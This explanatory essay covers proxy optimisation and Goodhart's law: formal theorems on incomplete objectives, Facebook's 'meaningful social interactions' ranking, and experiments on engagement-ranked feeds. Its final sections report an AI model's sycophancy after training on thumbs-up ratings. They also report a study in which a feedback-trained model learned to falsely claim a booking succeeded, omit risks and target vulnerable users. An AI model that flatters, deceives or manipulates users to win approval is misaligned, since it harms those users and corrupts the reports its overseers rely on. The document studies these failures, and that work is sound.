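A slightly wrong proxy does limited harm if its error is small for every possible outcome. If the proxy and the target never differ by more than 5 points, the outcome with the highest proxy score is at most 10 points worse than the best one, because its score can be 5 points too high and the best outcome's score 5 points too low. Optimising harder can't push the loss past 10 points. But a small change to the description of the target can cause a large error in the scores of some outcomes, and this is where the danger lies. For example, deleting the word "conscious" from the last row of the table of lives changes the optimum from 12 people awake to 20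 people in comas.

Carlsmith's main worry is that the fragility argument proves too much. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a good life inside a simulation. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, they are effectively paperclip maximisers relative to him. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, agree about most ordinary decisions. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which kind of pleasure is best.

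One reply is that humans would agree if they thought about their values for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Unless something like this limits how far people's values diverge, the argument implies that each person should distrust everyone else, and eventually their own future self, whose values may have changed slightly after they read a book or fell in love.

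Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans with that much power would produce something far better than paperclips. He suggests that if extremal Goodhart does little damage between people whose values differ, that is a clue to how much it would do with different kinds of AI.

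## A model feed that maximises two of four goods

The life-maximiser saved energy on whatever the designer's definition of a life left out, however tight that definition was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a general model of this pattern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several features of the world but can write only some of them into the objective, and a machine with limited resources maximises those. They ask when this leaves the designer worse off than before the machine started.

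Their example is a system that ranks posts in a social media feed. The designer cares about four goods: ad revenue (a), engagement quality (e), which means how meaningful people's interactions are, the diversity of the content (d) and the well-being of the community (w). The target is the sum of the four scores. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100:

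- target = a + e + d + w
- a² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100

Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer therefore uses a + e (ad revenue plus engagement quality) as the proxy, which leaves out diversity and well-being. Suppose also that no score can fall below 0.

Because the scores are squared, each extra point uses more of the budget than the last. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget of 100, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The best feed therefore spreads the budget evenly, with 5 points for each good and a target of 20.

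### Past the best feed

Suppose the feed starts with 3 points each for revenue and quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, which uses 90 units of the budget. The system raises revenue and quality together. Once the budget is used up, it also cuts diversity and well-being together.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
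| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The spare budget runs out in the second row. Until then, every point added to the proxy also adds a point to the target. After that, when revenue and quality each score x and the other two goods each score y, each further point for revenue and quality takes x/y points from the other two. That is 0.62 points in the second row, 1 point at the best feed and 7 points when the scores are 7 and 1. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the target by 1.86.

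On this path the system reaches the best possible feed at a proxy of 10 but continues past it, because the proxy can still rise to 14.14. The target drops below its starting value when the proxy reaches about 13.4. This is extremal Goodhart, and the relation between proxy and target first changes where the spare attention runs out. A system that cut diversity to zero before reducing well-being would follow a different path, on which the target peaks at about 19.9, but it would end at the same point.

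A neglected feed with every score at 2 has a target of 8 and most of its budget unspent. Maximising the same proxy takes it to the same final state, but here the target rises by about 6 points. Maximising a proxy can therefore fall far short of the best outcome and still be much better than doing nothing.

Adding a third good to the proxy would still leave the first feed's target below its starting value of 18. If the proxy sums k of the four goods, the feed ends with 10/√k points for each of those goods and none for the rest, so the target ends at 10√k. That is 10 for one good, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three.

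### Why the missing goods go to zero

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on some state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. The theorem assumes that the proxy is continuous and increases with each feature it includes, and that resource use is continuous and increases with every feature, including the omitted ones.

Suppose the system had settled on a feed with scores of 7, 7, 1 and 1. Cutting diversity from 1 to 0.5 would free 0.75 units of budget without changing the proxy. Spending them on revenue would raise revenue from 7 to about 7.05, which would raise the proxy. The original feed therefore did not maximise the proxy, and the system could not have settled on it. The same argument works whenever a feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum, however small the gain from cutting it.

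Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be bad. A referee quoted on NeurIPS's review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that the result depends heavily on the assumptions about strict increases. The complaint is fair, because the theorem covers goods that compete for resources, not goods that support each other. If unhappy users left the site, cutting well-being would reduce ad revenue, and the proof would fail at its first step. Keeping users reasonably happy would then help the system meet its objective, even though the objective didn't include happiness.

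In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) points out that the proof assumes nothing about the target, so the theorem also covers a designer who cares only about x but maximises y because the two have been correlated in the past. If x and y draw on the same resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum, however strong the correlation was.

### How far the target can fall

The feed's losses stop at a target of 14.1 because no score can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns features that can fall much further. Their feed is an awkward illustration of it, because a diversity score of −5 would use as much attention as a score of 5. The system would gain nothing by pushing diversity below 0, so the target would still end at 14.1 however low the scores could go. The assumption that resource use increases with every feature holds in the feed only for scores of 0 or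 more.

Neth has a two-feature example without this problem. The target is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The target is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If y cannot go below 0, maximising the proxy gives y = 0 and x of about 4.25, so the target is about 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x rises by only 0.07, to 4.32, and the target drops to about −5.7. If y could fall further, the system would keep lowering it for smaller and smaller gains in x.

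The second theorem states when losses of this kind are unavoidable. It concerns the set of states that the resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds, in which the target is at least some level u. The set is *compact* if, in this setting, it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or brings the target below u. If the set is compact for every u, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any feature the proxy omits, there is a threshold for that feature. If the feature is allowed to fall below the threshold, maximising the proxy leaves the target at u or less. The converse is also true, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

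To see why, take u = 0 in Neth's example. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy among those with a target of at least 0. In that state, x is about 4.318 and y is about −4.318. If y can fall slightly further, x can rise slightly further, which makes the proxy higher than in any state with a target of at least 0. A system that gets close enough to the maximum proxy must then end up in a state with a target below 0.

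Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive condition, based on the *sensitivity* of a feature. This is the gain in the target from a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the feed, a good with score s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so its sensitivity falls as it becomes more plentiful. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. Trades that were worthwhile at first then eventually become bad.

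### Neth's objections

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. It guarantees a loss only if some lower bound is low enough. His own example is compact, but a system that starts at x = y = 2, with a target of 4, and maximises x ends at 4.25. The lower bound on y prevents the loss. The theorem states this requirement, so the objection is to reading the theorem as a general account of why proxies fail.

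The condition is also too strong, since it excludes any target whose value has a lower limit. For such a target, some level u lies below the value of every state, so the set in the theorem contains everything the resources allow. That set is not compact because features can fall without limit. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states exactly as before, and maximising x still ends in the same corner, so the proxy is just as bad even though compactness now fails.

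Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state where the target is highest, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy cannot produce the best state. The model feed meets the condition because the best feed has 5 points each for diversity and well-being. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would give something to at least one party without a representative.

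Minimal Balance can fail. If x and y cannot be negative, x + y can be at most 5, and the target is x + 2y, then the target is highest when x = 0 and y = 5. A designer who used y as the proxy and ignored x would still maximise the target.

*Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave the designer worse off than doing nothing. The first feed narrowly satisfies this condition. The best possible feed without any diversity has 5.77 points for each of the other three goods and a target of 17.3, which is less than the first feed's 18. The neglected feed fails the condition because its target is only 8.

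Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. A feed with every score at 4 has a target value of 16. It fails the condition because a feed with no diversity could reach 17.3, but maximising the proxy still lowers its target value to 14.1. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy reduces both unmentioned goods to zero, so a loss is guaranteed if the starting feed has a higher target value than any feed with neither of them. In this example, that weaker condition holds for exactly the starting feeds that lose.

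Both conditions also require less of the target than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how the target ranks states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states it ranks highest. Someone who doubts that values have a precise numerical scale could therefore accept either condition.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well rounded, and there may be good reasons for the way things are. That seems right for a feed people have adjusted for years, but much less so for one nobody has maintained. The case against maximising a proxy therefore depends partly on how good things already are.

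### What the proxy costs

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the target's best possible value minus its value after maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* subtracts that same value from the target's starting value.

| Starting scores | Starting target | Final target | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 18 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 3.86 |
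| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 14.14 | 5.86 | −6.14 |

The ideal loss is the most points worth giving up to find out and maximise the real target. If doing so takes 4 points, the designer ends with 20 − 4 = 16, which is better than the proxy's 14.14. If it takes 7, the proxy is better. But the designer of the first feed can also leave it alone and keep 18 points, so for that designer measuring everything is worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.

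### Including every good

All the proxies so far leave something out. Neth notes that a proxy could also include every feature but weigh them wrongly, for example by using a plain sum when some features matter more than others. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still give up satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible.

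Their theorem depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, some proxy that increases with every feature will lower the target to a given level or below exactly when some state on the frontier has a target that low. In the feed, the frontier consists of the states that use the whole budget. The worst of them gives 10 points to one good and none to the others, for a target of 10. A proxy that includes all four goods can therefore lead to a lower target than the original proxy, which left out two of them.

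But such proxies have to be badly wrong. When the proxy is a weighted sum, the final scores in the feed are proportional to the weights. Giving revenue and quality twice the weight of the other goods leads to a target of about 19, and ten times the weight leads to about 15.5. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. For the feed, I would rather use a proxy that includes all four goods with roughly sensible weights than one that includes only two with perfect weights.

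### Changing the proxy

If no fixed proxy is good enough, the designer can restrict what the system does or change the proxy along the way. The simplest restriction is to hold constant the goods the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the target. The first feed then stops at 19.48, when its spare budget runs out, and the neglected feed reaches about 17.6.

To hold diversity and well-being constant, however, the system must track them, and the designer left them out because they were hard to measure. Holding them constant can also be a mistake. One of the NeurIPS referees gives the example of a growing tree whose height is not included in the proxy. The machine would have to keep cutting the tree back to keep its height constant. If the community became happier for some unrelated reason, the feed would have to make people less happy again.

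Another option is to give the system a new proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because the system might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The designer's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces the features the proxy omits only as much as needed to increase the proxy.

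For such a system, the proxy should consist of the features with the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy is also a gain in the target. In the first feed these features are revenue and quality, so the original proxy was a good initial choice. The designer then has to replace it before conditions change too much, so the system must not change the world faster than people can respond.

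This guarantee can fail before the feed is as good as possible. With scores of 4, 4, 4 and 7, the target is 19, but three goods are tied for the highest sensitivity. A two-good proxy must leave one of them out, and the system might take resources from that one.

Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each step, the proxy contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive features, and the system holds everything else constant. The system then moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best outcome, given compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the target and the constraint. The first feed reaches that outcome in four steps.

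| Proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Revenue + diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Quality + well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue + quality | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity + well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy in the table includes only two of the four goods, but over the four steps the designer has to measure all four and know how the target and the use of resources respond to each one. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure these things, and the NeurIPS referee who raised the tree example makes much the same point. Someone who knew the true target could give it to the system instead of a proxy.

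I think this objection is mostly right, but it slightly overstates what the method needs. To choose the next pair, the designer only has to know which good is most sensitive and which is least, not the exact value of every possible feed. In this example, those are the scarcest good and the most plentiful one. People may be able to judge this roughly even when they cannot put a number on well-being.

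### Stopping when things get worse

Neth himself suggests "chill optimization", in which the designer picks the best proxy available, lets the system maximise it until the target starts to fall, and then stops and looks for a better proxy. This needs less information, because the designer only has to know whether things are getting better or worse. Researchers have proposed similar early stopping for reinforcement learning.

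This method works well on the neglected feed, even though neither proxy it uses is right. If the system leaves diversity and well-being alone while it has unspent budget, the target climbs from 8 to about 17.6 and then begins to fall. The designer stops there and switches to a proxy made of diversity and well-being. The target rises again and reaches 20 when all four scores are 5, and the designer then stops for good.

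The method depends on noticing in time that the target has started to fall. In the first feed, a designer who stops when the proxy is at 12 instead of 10 loses about half a point, but one who waits until 14 loses 4 points. The harm from a bad feed may take months to appear, and by then the system may have made many more of the worst trades. A fall in the target is also hard to interpret, because a natural disaster or a hostile group could be making people unhappy while the feed is helping. The system also has to let people switch it off, although Neth thinks this is probably easier to arrange than finding the ideal proxy for every state.

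### Objectives written in advance

These theorems describe where optimisation ends up in the long run but not how quickly it gets there, and a company might replace its ranking system long before diversity reached zero. They also leave out strategy, so nobody in the model feed writes posts to exploit the ranking. They leave out uncertainty too, though Neth shows that the results still hold if each feature stands for its expected value. That version cannot represent a designer who cares about how the features vary together.

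In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) focus on uncertainty about which outcomes will be attainable. The designer has to write the objective before anyone knows this, while the machine learns it later and then acts on it. Describing one good outcome is not enough, because that outcome will probably be impossible. The objective needs to identify good alternatives for a vast number of situations.

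They prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designer's values a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable machine could bring about any one outcome. D measures how much better the result must be than what the machine would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. Suppose outcomes have values up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary objective would achieve 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. The objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million, and at least 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion.

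The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the requirement could remain enormous, but this depends on how broad the groups are and how likely it is that the machine can reach one.

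Limiting the machine's optimisation can also help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the designer's values can support a proxy that improves on uninformed behaviour, if the machine optimises it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law doesn't specify how gently the machine must optimise, and a cautious machine will miss some of the benefits that a more capable one could deliver.

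They think continually updating the objective is a promising way to keep more of those benefits. The designer could correct the machine as it acts, and the machine could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, so nobody would have to foresee every situation at the start. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

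## Feeds and chatbots rewarded for user reactions

Facebook ranked posts for billions of people, and unlike in the model feed, publishers and political parties could tailor their posts to the ranking. In January 2018 the head of Facebook's News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would now favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

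The company also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Most of the public evidence about the new ranking comes from the Journal's reporting and from later reports by other news organisations, which obtained documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed to Congress.

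### What Facebook added up

The new proxy was a weighted sum called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, takes these launch weights from an internal note of December 2017:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

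Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures for likes, reactions and comments, but different figures for replying to an invitation. "Significant" meant at least five different words or similar tokens, or a photo or video in a message or share. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who was interacting mattered more than how. They also used earlier experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each action kept people posting, not just how much it meant to them. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data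 & Society, pointed out that the note didn't mention asking anyone about the content of the posts or comments.

Suppose Facebook expects the following reactions to a photo of a friend's new puppy and to an article claiming that dog owners have ruined the local park.

| Action | Puppy photo | Points | Park article | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Reactions ("love" or "angry") | 20 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
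| Significant comments | 10 | 300 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Reshares with text | 0 | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | 230 | 600 | 130 | 1,820 |

The article gets fewer total reactions but about three times the score. If friends' interactions count in full and everyone arguing about the park belongs to the same group, the article still scores higher, at 910 to 600. It scores lower only if the people arguing are strangers, which brings its score to 546. The real ranking used predictions and thousands of other signals, so it would not have matched this calculation exactly.

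The formula also did not account for the content or tone of comments, so an argument could earn as many points as a friendly conversation. "You should be ashamed of yourself" was long enough to count as a significant comment, but "Congratulations!" was too short.

### Writing for the score

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing far better than anything else his company made. A list of things white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

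BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the matter, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then examined 13 other popular publishers and websites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties described similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a motive to blame the algorithm. But several parties in different countries gave similar accounts, which fit what the researcher found about publishers.

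This is adversarial Goodhart. Before 2018, a long comment thread was some evidence that a post had started a worthwhile conversation, partly because publishers had less to gain from provoking comments. Once comments determined who saw a post, publishers had a reason to produce them by any means that worked. Facebook foresaw the crudest version, and Mosseri promised in his announcement to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But an article can also draw comments by making people angry, without asking for them.

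The new ranking achieved some of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. The reports conflict on whether people spent more or less time on the site. But many of the users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had become worse.

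### Changing the weights

Facebook kept adjusting the formula, and the weight on emoji reactions got the most attention. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article, trace it through the documents:

| Date | Value of an "angry" reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

At the last step, "love" and "sad" went up to 2. Metz cites an internal post that scheduled these changes for about October 1. Data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face to express dislike, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often.

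After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on the platform didn't change. Staff had already proposed reducing the weight in 2019, so the company could have made this improvement a year earlier with no apparent loss of activity.

The weight on anger was probably not the main problem, though. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2.1 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. In the invented example, using the September 2020 values for reactions and leaving the other weights unchanged would give the photo 540 points and the article 1,520. To put the photo ahead, Facebook would also have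 to cut the weight on significant comments and reshares from 30 points to less than 5.5.

Facebook's data scientists particularly blamed the weight the formula gave to reshares, because misinformation and violent content were unusually common in reshared posts. They focused on a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed along a chain of strangers. Facebook reduced this part for political and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending the change. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

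That condition meant using MSI to evaluate changes intended to correct its own flaws. If MSI wrongly counts hostile arguments as meaningful, a change that prevents them will lower MSI, so a drop in the score might have meant that the change was working.

Another weakness was that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a handful scored as high as a billion. Facebook could penalise a harmful post by halving its score, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million, enough to stay at the top of the feed. Capping scores or removing harmful posts from the ranking would have avoided this problem.

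Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in the United States had been growing for decades. This is true, but the internal researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with them. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts.

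### What people click and what they want

Facebook's documents don't show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from the accounts people had chosen to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking predicted actions such as replying and retweeting. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed.

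Participants read the two sets of tweets mixed together in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
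| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than political tweets shown only because they were recent. Ranking for engagement seems to have made the selection of political tweets worse, presumably because people often reply to things that annoy them. Random error in the proxy, like the miscounts in the reserve census, would not normally have this effect. The comparison is imperfect because Twitter's ranking could also include tweets from accounts the person didn't follow.

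Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and hostility than Twitter's.

Almost all of the drop in hostility came from the new feed showing fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided. A real platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so it might find polite posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

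### Experiments on live feeds

An audit of this kind cannot show whether a different ranking would change people's attitudes for more than a moment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) tested this on X, formerly Twitter. A browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and another added more of them.

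Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Likes, reshares and time on the site did not change significantly, so a platform may lose little engagement by moving these posts down.

A larger and longer experiment found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election, with 9,386 participants. Some moved constructive posts up, one also moved toxic posts down, and another added news from reliable sources. On average across the five, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, and the full index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard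 deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences.

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. If X's own ranking had been maximising time on the site, no other ranking could have increased it. A platform can therefore use a poor proxy and also fail to maximise it, in which case some improvements can be made without lowering the proxy.

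Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because publishers would have a reason to write different posts. That is plausible given what happened at Facebook, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test it. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

Turning off a ranking algorithm doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way produced no comparable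 change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effects when it replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. This may be partly because most people in such a study have already spent years with a ranked feed.

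It is less clear whether ordinary users also change what they post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Ranking posts by engagement made people think emotional and partisan posts were more normal than they were, and this was linked to a stronger intention to write such posts.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a field experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets researchers build their own feeds. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, a feed ranked by engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage than a chronological feed before the vote and nearly 80% more after it, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. But a summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reports no significant change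 in how much users engaged with outrage or toxic posts. The experiment could rule out large effects but not small ones. So far, the evidence that rankings influence publishers and parties, who study their figures and depend on them, is better than the evidence that rankings change how everyone else behaves.

In the Bluesky data, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. When the proxy is total clicks, these few people have most of the influence over whether everyone else sees such posts.

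### A reward from the thumbs-up button

Developers can also train chatbots on users' reactions. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made its responses markedly more *sycophantic*, or overly aimed at pleasing people. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

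OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

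OpenAI gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval is added with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 8.8 to 7.8. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 10.5 to 10, even though it still scores two points lower on the main signal.

The thumbs signal may have been only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

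Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, and compared thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because most of these figures also measure whether people like the model, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

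OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release even when the figures look good. These changes add evidence that doesn't come from the approval score, but they depend on someone being willing to delay a release because of a tester's hunch, which OpenAI declined to do in April.

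### Learning which users to fool

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many users received it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how a model could learn behaviour that is much harder to spot. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. They tried four settings:

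- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that it had made the booking.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
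- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The false booking is an example of causal Goodhart, because the lie improves the rating without booking a ticket.

In a further test of the therapy chats, most simulated users gave sensible feedback, but some vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them this encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

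Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while for vulnerable users the figures are 20% and 90%. Giving everyone good advice gets an average approval of 78.8%, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users, and good advice to the rest, gets 80.2%. The gain is small, but a system that maximises approval will do this if it can tell the two groups apart.

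Averages also hide the harm. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and the model treats all of them badly and everyone else well, only 20 conversations in 1,000 are harmful. Williams and colleagues trained a model with that share of vulnerable users, and it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

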